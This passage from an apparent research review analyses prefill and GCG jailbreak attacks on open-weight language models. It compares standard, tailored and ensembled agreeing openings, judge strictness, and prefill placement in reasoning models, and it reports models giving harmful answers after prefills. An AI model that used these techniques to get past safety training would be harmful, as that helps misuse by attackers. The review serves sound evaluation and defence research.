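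An opening's NLL depends on its length and on the request, which complicates the comparison. Each further token can only add to the NLL, so a long opening looks less natural than a short one even if every word in it is ordinary. Zhu and colleagues found that longer openings tended to draw more harmful answers but were also less likely at the outset. If a model would normally refuse the request, every agreeing opening is improbable, and "natural" can only mean less improbable than other agreeing openings.

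Naturalness matters most when the opening is a target, because the attack has to get the model to write it. In one check on Llama 3, Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard phrase with a slightly shorter version, and the attack reached a lower loss while its success rate stayed the same or rose a little. In a prefill test the tester supplies the words, so an improbable opening is no harder to use. The argument for a natural prefill is that it puts the model in a position it might have reached by itself, and that a model may respond differently to words it can recognise as not its own.

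### Changing only the target

Zhu and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and attacked four open-weight models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, and Gemma 2 9B from Google. They ran GCG with the standard target string, then with openings chosen for each model and request that had a low NLL and a high success rate as prefills. The attack was otherwise the same, and each result is an average over four runs.

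In one setting GCG added 40 tokens of text to the request. Changing the target raised the ASR on Llama 3 from 16.4% to 69.7%, or from about 8 of the 50 requests to about 35. On Llama 3.1 it rose from 16.5% to 53.5%, on Gemma 2 from 9.5% to 51.0%, and on Llama 2 from 26.1% to 38.6%.

When GCG could add only 20 tokens, the standard target scored 12.8% on Llama 3, 16.8% on Llama 3.1 and 11.2% on Gemma 2. Doubling that limit raised the score by less than four percentage points on Llama 3 and not at all on the other two, while the tailored targets gained between 8 and 15 points on these models. A tester who saw only the standard figures might have concluded that the attack had reached its limit and that the models were fairly robust.

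Most of the improvement came from replacing the standard phrase with a single better opening. With 40 added tokens, targeting four openings instead of one raised the ASR on Llama 3.1 from 53.5% to 61.0%, but changed it on the other three models by no more than about two points in either direction. Progress towards any of the four openings counted in a single attack, so this was not an ensemble test, in which the tester prefills each opening separately and judges each answer.

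In the other setting, GCG wrote the whole 40-token message and the model never received the original request. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers, which respond to some other question:

| Model | Target | Harmful answer | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Standard | 42.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
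| Llama 2 7B Chat | Tailored | 72.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 14.1% | 16.2% | 35.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tailored | 79.5% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 47.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tailored | 58.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 7.4% | 0.7% | 10.1% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Tailored | 51.2% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 36.9% |

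Gemma 2 is the clearest example of misspecification. With the standard target, it refused outright in fewer than 1% of cases but gave a harmful answer in only 7.4%, because it usually answered a different question. A better target raised the ASR to 51.2% without any change to the model, so the low ASR with the standard target was not evidence that the model was safe.

The paper's abstract quotes the Llama 3 result from this table, rounded to 14% and 80%. With AutoDAN, a second automated attack, the rise on the same model was even larger, from 5.2% to 77.9%. Llama 3 is the extreme case. For Llama 3.1, the rise was only 12 points in the table and 9 with AutoDAN, and the share of unfaithful answers did not fall.

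### How much depends on the judge

Incomplete and unfaithful answers are hard to score because they often open with agreement and look like compliance at a glance. Zhu and colleagues built a stricter judge and checked it, along with three existing judges, against 800 answers they had labelled by hand. Their judge agreed with the human labels 91.8% of the time on average, and the others between 85.5% and 89.3%. All four did worst on Gemma 2.

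The size of the improvement depends heavily on the choice of judge. For the Llama 3 result in the table, the standard target scored 27.8% with the HarmBench judge and 38.0% with the JailbreakBench judge, but only 14.1% with the new judge. The tailored target scored between 79.5% and 84.2% with all four judges. The improvement therefore holds under every judge, but ranges from a little more than twofold under the most lenient to more than fivefold under the strictest. A lenient judge partly hides misspecification by counting some of the empty agreements as successes.

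### Models that begin to comply and then correct themselves

Some of the incomplete answers stopped after restating the request. In others, the model wrote the agreeing opening and then added that it could not help. The bookshop's chatbot would do the same if it wrote "Sure, here is the ending of the book" and then said that it doesn't give away endings. Zhu and colleagues suggested that newer models may have had deeper safety training, which teaches them to avoid the usual openings or to correct themselves afterwards.

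They then concluded more broadly that "current safety alignment fails to generalize to new prefixes". They reason that developers have to write the harmful openings for such training themselves, so the model learns to recover after similar openings, and a different one gets past the training. This is plausible and would explain the results on Llama 3. But the experiment changed several things at once, some of them unrelated to generalisation.

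The tailored targets were more natural and so easier for GCG to elicit, which may explain part of the rise in ASR. The refusals give a rough idea of how much this mattered, because a direct refusal usually means that the attack failed to make the target likely enough. With 40 tokens added to the request, refusals by Llama 3 fell from 37.3% to 12.1%. Among the answers that were not refusals, the harmful share rose from about 26% to 79%. If refusals had fallen but this share had stayed the same, the ASR would have risen from 16.4% to only about 23%. Most of the rise therefore came from what the model wrote after avoiding a refusal, which favours the explanation of Zhu and colleagues over easier elicitation.

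However, the tailored openings may have led to better continuations because they fitted the particular request and so gave the model more information about what to write next, not because they got around its safety training. This matters especially when GCG generated the whole message, because the model then never saw the request. An off-topic answer there may show only that the model lacked information about what the attacker wanted.

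Prefill tests of Llama 3 8B also count against the idea that it had learned to recover from the standard phrase. In the circuit-breaker tests, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 84.9% of requests after a version of that phrase. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports similar rates after HarmBench's standard targets, even with the paper's own defence in place. The requests and judges differed from those of Zhu and colleagues, but hardly by enough to explain the gap between 14% and 85%. As with R2D2, the same words seem to work much better when a tester writes them into the answer than when a distorted message gets the model to produce them.

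Zhu and colleagues still found a correlation between the two uses. Across the four models and 50 requests, when an opening succeeded more often as a prefill, attacks aimed at it also tended to succeed more often, even if the absolute rates were far apart.

The results also reflect a selection effect, because Zhu and colleagues chose openings that already worked well as prefills on the model under attack. Their results show that weak spots exist, which is enough for someone who wants to know the worst case. They don't show how a model would do against an opening picked without regard to its success, although the word "generalize" suggests that they do.

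All four models had only their developers' safety training, with no added defence such as recovery examples or circuit breakers. *AdvPrefix* gives good reason to test whether such defences generalise to new openings, but it does not include that test. An experiment showing that a defence fails to generalise would have to train a model to recover after certain openings, prefill different ones on the same requests, and find that it recovers less often.

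### Ordinary text continuation as an alternative explanation

Perhaps the training never taught these models to recover from any opening, familiar or new. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides evidence for this from small open-weight models, most with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Six agreeing prefills of different length and wording cut refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%, and most cut them to 7% or less. If the models had learned to resist the standard phrase in particular, it should have been a weaker attack than the rest, but it left only 3% of refusals in place on the main test model, Qwen2.5-1.5B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

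Kwon then examined why the prefill affects the answer so strongly. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and researchers can block attention from one stretch of text to another. Kwon blocked it from the early part of the answer to the prefill, and compared the result with a control that blocked an equal amount of attention elsewhere. Kwon ran this test on the base version of the model, which had no safety training for a prefill to defeat. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, and stayed at 64% in the control. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

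A prefill therefore affects a model even before any safety training. Kwon attributes most of the effect to ordinary text continuation, since agreement in a text is usually followed by compliance, and a small remainder to something specific to safety-trained models. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that base models also continue a prefilled refusal.

Kwon's measurements also show that an unfamiliar opening does not stop the model from recognising a harmful request, which rules out one way training might fail to generalise. A simple classifier, applied to the model's internal numbers at the end of the request, scored the requests that the model went on to answer between 0.91 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means harmful. A prefill cannot lower that score, because the model computes those numbers before it reaches the answer.

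The two explanations predict different results. If safety training covers some openings and misses others, a model should recover after the ones it covers and fail after the others. If the training covers none of them, all agreeing openings should work about equally well. Kwon's results mostly fit the second prediction, although the range of 0% to 37% means wording may still matter. Kwon tested small models without added defences and detected refusals by searching for set phrases. A model that has learned to recover from particular openings could behave quite differently.

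### Irrelevant words at the start of the answer

If a prefill works by moving the model past the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect, then perhaps any words would do. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tested this with a control condition. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to six models that were current in early 2025, and began the answers with text that had nothing to do with the request. In a second control they left the answer alone and asked in the user's message for a particular opening. They compared both with a fixed agreeing prefill and with prefills that a second language model tailored to each request. These are the success rates according to a language model acting as judge:

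| Model | Opening requested in the message | Irrelevant prefill | Fixed agreeing prefill | Tailored prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57% | 4.42% | 57.11% | 99.61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38% | 6.15% | 48.65% | 87.83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.19% | 1.92% | 36.53% | 85.27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.15% | 7.88% | 90.96% | 99.23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.38% | 1.15% | 4.03% | 12.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.77% | 3.46% | 12.11% | 22.69% |

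The irrelevant prefills succeeded in only about 1% to 8% of cases. On the first four models in the table, the agreeing prefill succeeded between about 8 and 19 times as often. The meaning of the words therefore matters, and filling the first positions of the answer is not enough. The model can still refuse after an irrelevant sentence, but a refusal is unlikely after an agreement. Adding openings that don't commit the model to an answer would therefore enlarge a set of test prefills and lower its average success rate without testing the defence any harder.

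Li and colleagues do not give a rate for the same requests with no prefill, so it is unclear whether the irrelevant text had any effect.

The last two columns of the table compare a fixed prefill with tailored ones, a comparison that the GCG experiments of Zhu and colleagues did not make. On Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, the fixed prefill failed on more than half of the requests that a tailored one could get answered. The comparison is uneven because the fixed prefill had one try at each request while the tailored ones could have several, and more tries also give a judge more chances to report a false success. Still, a tester who used only the fixed prefill would have rated Gemini 2.0 Pro much more robust than DeepSeek V3, with attack success rates of 37% and 57%, even though tailored prefills succeeded against both on more than 85% of requests.

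Even the agreeing prefill had little effect on the two Claude models, differing from the irrelevant text by only about 3 and 9 percentage points. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's answers to the tailored prefills often broke off after a few words, and suspected that a separate filter was detecting harmful content and stopping them. If so, the low figures partly measure the filter rather than the model's own training.

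## 2026: three small variants of the phrase tested together

Li and colleagues needed a second language model to write their tailored prefills, but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, used openings that take no skill to write. They tried an ensemble of three prefills, the standard phrase and two simple variants, on every request. They measured its any-success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one of the three got a harmful answer.

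The ensemble was apparently a late addition. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis posted the paper on January 19, 2026, with an abstract that compares a single inserted phrase with GCG and doesn't mention combining several. That version reported results for separate variants, and the revision for a workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, added the combined count. The revision also changed the meaning of "sockpuppetting", the word in the title. In January it meant starting the model's answer with an acceptance phrase, but in the revised paper it means an automated attack that searches for text to place inside the answer, and the simple insertion is called a "prefill attack". A success rate for sockpuppetting therefore refers to a different attack depending on which version it comes from.

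### The three openings

The first opening is the standard phrase followed by a restatement of the request, as in "Sure, here is how to bake bread". The second keeps the same wording and changes only the punctuation and layout at the end. The third rewrites the request as a heading, like the title of an article. None of them adds any information to the request, so the tester doesn't need to know the subject or have access to the model's internal numbers.

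A punctuation mark or line break is a token like any other to a language model, so adding one to the end of a sentence changes the probabilities of whatever comes next, even if a person would take both versions to mean the same thing. In ordinary text, different things follow an unfinished sentence, a finished one and a heading.

Small changes can also alter how the software divides the text into tokens. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis mention the file ending ".json", which may be one token in one place but two when a space comes before it. Two laboratories that believe they are using the same prefill can therefore give the model different tokens if one of them adds a space.

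The circuit-breaker researchers had also noticed this sensitivity, but they reported results for only one ending. Testing the variants separately shows how much the choice of ending affects the score.

### How the experiment worked

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They sent each of the first 100 requests in AdvBench to each model four times, once with no prefill and once with each of the three openings, for a total of 1,200 answers.

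Dotsinski and Eustratiadis stopped at 100 requests because they also wanted to compare the prefills with GCG, which had to run a new search for every request. Those searches took about 64 hours on a data-centre processor. Writing and judging all the answers in the prefill experiment took about 7 hours, so each additional opening took less than 2 hours for all three models together. Because the prefills took so little time, they later ran them on all 520 AdvBench requests.

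The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token, so a given request and prefill always produce the same answer. Any gain from an ensemble must therefore come from the differences between the openings, whereas with random sampling even three attempts with an identical phrase would succeed on more requests than one attempt. The drawback is that a model that came close to complying gets the same score as one that was almost certain to refuse.

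Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used another language model to judge the answers. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, but when they read its verdicts they found that it reported refusals too often, especially when an answer warned about the dangers and then helped anyway. They replaced it with Gemma 3 27B, which is larger and newer than the Gemma model they were testing. It classified each answer as refusal or compliance, counting irrelevant answers as refusals and answers that gave useful information as compliance, even if they started by declining.

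Without a prefill, the models hardly ever complied. On an overlapping set of 100 requests, numbers 26 to 125 in AdvBench, Gemma complied with 3, Llama with 5 and Qwen with none. The openings therefore account for nearly all the successes in the prefill experiment.

### Results for the ensemble and for single openings

On the first 100 requests, the any-success rate was 22% for Gemma, 90% for Llama and 99% for Qwen. To see what the ensemble contributed, one has to compare these rates with those of the openings taken singly. For Gemma and Llama, the clearest single rates come from the full set of 520 requests:

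| Model | Requests | Standard phrase | Best single opening | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 520 | similar to the best | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 520 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 61% | 98% | 99% |

The January text also gives 77.1%, and Do cites that figure for Llama. It can't be a result for 100 requests, where every rate would be a whole percentage, but it matches 401 out of 520. The two sets gave similar results. On the smaller set, the ensemble's lead over the best single opening was slightly larger for Llama and slightly smaller for Gemma.

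The conference listing of *Sockpuppetting* gives the gain over the standard phrase as "up to 38%". This figure is in percentage points and refers to Qwen, where the ensemble raised the success rate from 61% to 99%, a relative increase of 62%.

The requests that a model seemed to resist are more informative for someone testing a defence. Qwen gave no harmful answer to 39 of the 100 requests after the standard phrase, so a tester using only that phrase would have counted all 39 as safe. One of the other two openings drew a harmful answer to 38 of them. Llama resisted the standard phrase on 119 of 520 requests but gave a harmful answer to 55 of these (46%) after another opening. On Gemma, the most successful opening failed on 400 requests, and the other two together succeeded on only 20 of those.

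### How much an ensemble can add

The any-success rate has simple limits. Let *r<sub>j</sub>* be the success rate of opening *j* on a fixed set of requests. Every request on which the best opening succeeds also counts as a success for the ensemble, so the any-success rate can't be lower than the best single rate. It is highest when no two openings succeed on the same request, in which case the single rates simply add up. Since no rate can exceed 100%,

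$$\max_j r_j \;\le\; r_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_j r_j\Big)$$

How much the successes overlap determines where the result falls between these limits. Suppose a tester asks the bookshop's chatbot for the endings of ten novels, making each request three times and beginning the chatbot's answer with opening A, then B, then C. The table shows two invented outcomes, with the novels numbered 1 to 10.

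| Opening | Success rate | Endings revealed, much overlap | Endings revealed, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 30% | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 30% | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 10 |
| At least one | | 1 to 4 (40%) | 1 to 10 (100%) |

Each opening's success rate is the same in both outcomes, as is the mean of 33%. With much overlap, openings B and C add no further successes and the chatbot protects six novels against everything the tester tried, whereas it protects none if there is no overlap. Readers can't distinguish the outcomes from the three rates alone, so a paper has to report the combined count or the result for each request.

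An ensemble can also beat the standard phrase without much help from combining openings, simply because it includes a better one. The total gain is the sum of these two effects:

$$r_{\text{any}} - r_{\text{standard}} = (r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{standard}}) + (r_{\text{any}} - r_{\text{best}})$$

The first bracket measures the gain from including a better opening, and the second measures the gain from combining it with the others. For Qwen, the 38 points divide into 37 and 1, and the 1 point represents one request out of 100. At least 60 of the 61 requests on which the attack succeeded with the standard phrase must also have succeeded with the best variant, because otherwise the any-success rate would have been higher than 99%.

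On Llama, by contrast, the standard phrase was the best of the three openings, so the first bracket is zero. The whole gain of 10.6 points came from requests on which the standard phrase failed and another opening succeeded. On Gemma, combining the openings added 3.8 points to the rate of the best single opening.

Even if one well-chosen variant is enough, as the Qwen result might suggest, a tester can't know beforehand which one to choose, and no single opening came first on all three models. Someone who had chosen the standard phrase after testing Llama would have underestimated Qwen's weakness by more than a third. Each opening takes less than 2 hours of computing, so it's easier to run all three than to guess which will work best.

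The limits also show that a good score on one phrase guarantees little. If the standard phrase has a success rate of 3%, the any-success rate of an ensemble containing it is at least 3% on the same requests and with the same judge, but could be as high as 100%. The circuit-breaker result of 3.3% for Llama 3 8B is a minimum of this kind. Adding openings cannot lower the any-success rate, so the result for three openings is also a minimum for any larger set that includes them.

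### Why the models responded differently

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a model may "reject" an opening that differs too much from how it usually writes. None of the three models tended to begin with "Sure", even when answering innocent requests, which agrees with what Zhu and colleagues had found for Llama 3.

This explanation doesn't fit all the results. If an unnatural beginning were the main obstacle, the standard phrase should have done badly on Llama 3.1, but it was the most successful of the three there. The experiment also didn't measure the probability each model assigned to each opening, which would be the obvious way to check the explanation. Three openings and three models are too few to separate the effect of naturalness from the effects of length, punctuation and other differences.

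A more specific explanation for Gemma's low rates is that it often produced something close to an acceptance phrase and then declined, sometimes without attempting a smooth transition. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed this when reading answers from their other experiments. All three models did it at times, Gemma most often and Qwen least. A model that contradicts its own opening should do well on a prefill test whatever the exact punctuation, and the ensemble did add little on Gemma. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis consider this behaviour desirable and recommend that developers train for it, as Qi and colleagues had done with their recovery examples.

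Even so, a rate of 22% or 27% doesn't show that Gemma 7B resists prefills in general. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the beginnings of actual harmful answers, the same model's ASR rose above 50%. They also used different requests and a different judge, so the difference may not be due to the openings alone. But all three openings in the ensemble introduce an answer and stop before giving any of it, so an ensemble of this kind can't detect a weakness that appears only once the answer has begun.

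### How far to trust the percentages

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis read a sample of the judge's verdicts and found no mistakes serious enough to change the ranking of the attacks. They didn't calculate an error rate, and they caution that the absolute figures depend on a single judge that they checked only lightly.

Earlier results for Llama 3.1 8B support that caution. Xue and colleagues also used AdvBench requests and a language model as judge, but measured a success rate of 22.9% after a six-token prefill, compared with 77.1% here for the standard phrase. That gap is about five times as large as the gain from the ensemble on the same model. The prefills differed in length and the judges differed in strictness, and it's impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

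Comparisons within the experiment are much more reliable, because only the opening changed between conditions, not the requests, models or judge. A judge that is somewhat too lenient or too strict would probably shift the results for all three openings in the same direction, so it is very unlikely to explain the difference between 61% and 98% on Qwen. The small gains are less certain, because an any-success rate can never fall below the best single rate. Even a few mistaken verdicts on the weaker openings will therefore look like an advantage for the ensemble, and the 20 additional requests on Gemma are few enough for this to matter.

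### No added defence

The three models had only their developers' safety training. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis didn't test recovery examples, circuit breakers or any other added defence. Their results show that an ordinary model's score can depend heavily on small changes to the standard phrase. This is a reason to suspect that a defence which passes with the standard phrase could fail with a small variant of it, but it doesn't show that this happens.

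If a defended model's training covers only one phrase, its any-success rate could be far above its rate for that phrase, with an even wider gap than on Qwen. If the training works after any opening, the two rates should be close. Reporting both rates for a defended model could distinguish these cases.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise researchers to evaluate defences on a range of prefills, and write that to their knowledge nobody had yet done this with an ensemble. In January they had claimed more broadly that no earlier work had focused on reducing the risk from inserted openings, overlooking the recovery examples and circuit breakers of 2024. The narrower claim fits the record better, because the researchers behind those defences did not report an any-success rate. Later in 2026, *INSEP* compared several defences against attacks that included prefilling.

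## February 2026: a test with 23 kinds of opening on 50 models

All three openings in *Sockpuppetting* only announce an answer, but an answer can begin in many other ways. A month after that paper appeared, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published a much larger ensemble test. They wrote 23 kinds of prefill with five wordings each and tried all 115 on 50 open-weight models. They call it the largest study of prefill attacks to date. The earlier *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) covered seven kinds and 14 models.

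### The requests, the openings and the models

The main set of requests comes from *ClearHarm*. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built it because they were dissatisfied with older collections. Those collections include requests for medical advice or for arguments supporting extreme political opinions, which some developers want their models to answer. They also include requests that become acceptable after a tiny edit. For example, a request for a program that posts hate speech becomes an ordinary programming question if the word "hate" is removed.

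ClearHarm has 179 requests, all about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional or cyber weapons. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to avoid anything with a legitimate use. A high success rate on ClearHarm is therefore hard to dismiss as a disagreement about what a model should refuse. The researchers also found that many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older sets were much less useful for getting this kind of information.

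Some of the 23 kinds of prefill are plain agreements. Others garble an agreement, for instance by spelling its words backwards or breaking them up with punctuation, and others are more elaborate texts. Most mention the subject of the request, so the researchers filled in the wording for each request. They didn't tailor the general set to any particular model.

The 50 models range from 0.6 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Thirteen are base models, and the other 37 have only their developers' safety training, so none has an added defence such as recovery examples or circuit breakers.

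As in their other measurements, the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed, and neither judge saw the prefill.

### Two ways to combine 115 results

Each request produces 115 verdicts per model, and the researchers summarise them in two ways. Let *s<sub>ijw</sub>* be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to request *i* after wording *w* of kind *j*, and 0 otherwise. A kind succeeds on a request if any of its five wordings does:

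$$s_{ij} = \max_{w = 1,\dots,5} s_{ijw}$$

The any-success rate and the best-single rate are then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{179}\sum_{i=1}^{179} \max_{j}\, s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{j}\, \frac{1}{179}\sum_{i=1}^{179} s_{ij}$$

The formulas differ only in the order of the two steps. The any-success rate is calculated by checking whether any kind of opening succeeds on each request, then averaging over the requests. This corresponds to an attacker who tries every kind on each request. The best-single rate is calculated by averaging over the requests for each kind, then taking the highest average. This corresponds to an attacker who has to use the same kind throughout, so the best-single rate can't exceed the any-success rate.

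The word "single" is a little misleading, because even the best-single rate allows five tries at each request. Suppose five wordings of one kind each get the bookshop's chatbot to reveal the endings of two novels out of ten, with no overlap between them. Each wording has a success rate of 20%, but the kind as a whole has a rate of 100%. In *Sockpuppetting*, the best single opening was one fixed pattern with one try, so the two papers' best-single rates are not directly comparable.

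### The same number of attempts without a prefill

A model that draws its words at random can give a different answer each time, so even a rare lapse will turn up with enough attempts. If the bookshop's chatbot gives away an ending in one conversation out of fifty, a customer who asks 115 times has about a 90% chance of hearing it at least once, even without manipulating the chatbot. An any-success rate over 115 prefills would include such lapses and some mistakes by the judges, which also accumulate over many attempts.

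Struppek and colleagues therefore sent every request 115 times without a prefill and counted the successes the same way. The difference between the success rates with and without a prefill is a fair estimate of how much the openings contributed.

For some models, the prefills added little. Llama 3.1 8B reached an any-success rate of 98.3% with prefills in this test, but it also gave a harmful answer at least once to 93.3% of the requests without any prefill. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had measured an any-success rate of 87.7% for this model with prefills. Without prefills, they had found it complying with only 5 requests out of 100, but they made one attempt at each and used greedy decoding.

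### Results for six large models

The control matters less for most of the large recent models, which seldom gave harmful answers to plain requests. These are the results for the six that the researchers discuss in most detail:

| Model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best-single rate | Any-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
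| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

For five of the six models, nearly every request got a harmful answer with at least one of the openings. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted best, but at least one opening still worked on about 75% of requests. The any-success rates were also high on StrongREJECT, an older and broader set of requests, ranging from 79.6% to 96.5%.

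The benefit of a large ensemble is also clearest for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Its most successful kind of prefill worked on 58 of the 179 requests. A tester who had used only that kind would have counted the other 121 as safe, but the remaining 22 kinds drew harmful answers to 77 of them. Using all 23 kinds therefore raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, compared with about 3 for DeepSeek-R1, whose most successful kind already had a 96% success rate. A well-defended model is likely to resemble Qwen3-Next Thinking more than DeepSeek-R1, because each kind of opening will have a low success rate, leaving plenty of room for the combined rate to be higher.

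Some of the attack failures among the remaining 25% of requests probably have more to do with what the model can write, or with what both judges classify as harmful, than with its safety training. The researchers also tested copies of three of these models whose refusals other developers had removed by editing the weights. With no prefill and five attempts per request, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of the requests, only slightly more than the original did under the ensemble.

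FAR.AI has since found the same gap between plain and prefilled requests in newer models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request sent directly, but that a prefilled answer succeeded on 99.6%. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported success rates of 0.3% for direct requests and up to 99.4% with one fixed opening. Neither result comes from an ensemble, but when a single opening succeeds almost every time, the tester doesn't need others to show that the model is vulnerable.

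### Generic agreement is one of the weaker openings

Success rates varied widely among the 23 kinds. A generic agreement, which says the model will help but not with what, had an average success rate of 19.6% on the six large models. When the agreement also named the request, the average rose to 47.1%. The most successful kind averaged 73.7%, while garbled text did badly throughout.

Setting these averages beside the means of the columns in the table above gives an idea of how much a tester's choice matters:

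| What the tester tries on each request | Attempts | Average over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 115 | 24% |
| Generic agreement | 5 | 19.6% |
| Agreement that names the request | 5 | 47.1% |
| The kind with the highest average | 5 | 73.7% |
| The best kind for each model | 5 | 79% |
| All 23 kinds | 115 | 95% |

A tester who used only generic agreement as the opening would have put the danger at about a fifth of its measured size. Even that estimate is generous, because it counts a request as a success if any of five wordings worked. The success rate by that count was 19.6%, so the average rate for a single generic wording must be between 3.9% (if only one wording worked on each of those requests) and 19.6% (if all five did).

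Naming the request probably helps because it commits the model to a subject. If the bookshop chatbot's answer opens only with an agreement to help, it can continue naturally with a plot summary that stops before the murder is solved. The same summary would look odd after an opening that promises the ending of a particular novel.

The standard phrase "Sure, here is" is close to a generic agreement when used on its own. In AdvBench's format, it also names the request. The prefill tests of circuit breakers and R2D2 used this longer form, so they tested those defences against an opening of medium strength. A generic agreement alone is one of the easier tests for a defence to pass.

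Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, still used a single generic opening to test two defences for Llama 3.1 8B. The opening raised the success rate by at most nine points, but it had about as little effect on the same model without the defences, so this test can't show whether they work.

Using one stronger opening everywhere would be a clear improvement, but it would not replace an ensemble, because several kinds of opening did well on some models and badly on others. Openings matched to a model's own style also raised the success rate on models that had resisted the general set, so the any-success rate for all 23 kinds is a lower bound on true exposure.

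### Model size

The researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family and found little sign that larger ones resist the attacks better, even though larger models are more capable and usually better at recognising what a user wants. The any-success rate for the safety-trained Llama 3 models was 96.6% at 1 billion parameters and 97.2% at 405 billion.

Rates this close to 100% leave almost no room for differences, so the control without prefills is more informative. Without a prefill, the smallest Llama model gave a harmful answer at least once to 83.7% of the StrongREJECT requests, and the largest to 29.1%. With prefills, the rates were 93.0% and 90.7%. The largest model was much better at refusing plain requests, but prefilling removed nearly all of that advantage. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety alignment.

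In one family, the larger models did worse. The any-success rate for the reasoning versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in mid-2025 rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the models' design may play a part, because the larger ones use only some of their parameters for each token, but three models are too few to tell whether it does.

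Larger models in the original Qwen3 family were not consistently more resistant. The best-single rate fell fairly steadily from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, but was 81.6% again at 32 billion. The any-success rate was about 90% or higher for all of these models, which obscured the differences between them.

Evidence from other kinds of jailbreak is weaker but doesn't contradict this. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and the attacks' success rate. Larger models tended to resist better, but with so few models the result was not statistically significant. In that test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was much more resistant than a Mistral model with 7 billion. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost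 no correlation (0.11) among small models, and larger ones were more vulnerable to some attacks. A tester can't assume from a model's size alone that it will pass.

### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, so a tester has to decide where to put the prefill. For most of these models, Struppek and colleagues put it at the start of the reasoning. Successful attacks then typically produced the harmful content in the reasoning, and the model often refused afterwards in its final answer. The researchers count this as a success for the attacker because the details appear before the refusal, and anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

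The position of the prefill can change the result greatly. When the prefill was in its reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B had an any-success rate of 25.1%, and it usually explained why it could not allow the request and then refused. When the prefill was in the final answer, the rate was 100%, which is the figure in the table of large models. A paper that reported only the first rate would make the model look fairly robust. A single "prefill" score for a reasoning model therefore means little unless the paper says whether the tester prefilled the reasoning or the final answer.

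The two judges also disagreed most on these models. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the any-success rate was 95.5% with the first judge alone and 100% with the second, but 75.4% when both had to call the same answer harmful. On about a fifth of the requests, then, each judge called at least one of the 115 answers harmful, but they never agreed on one. The gap was wider for the best-single rate, which was 87.7% and 97.2% for the separate judges and 32.4% for the two together. The results for GPT-OSS 120B with the prefill in its reasoning were, in the same order, 40.2%, 84.4% and 25.1%.

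One answer printed in the paper suggests a reason. The model gave harmful content in its reasoning and then refused. The first judge, instructed that a later refusal does not cancel harmful content, rated the answer just high enough to count. The second judge rated it harmless. Because both judges had to agree, the attack was counted as a failure, even though the researchers consider such answers harmful. If this happened often, the rule made models that refuse late look safer than they are. The rule is still useful, because a single lenient judge would have put nearly every model close to 100%, but without it the figure of 75% for the most resistant model would have been considerably higher.

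### How far the results reach

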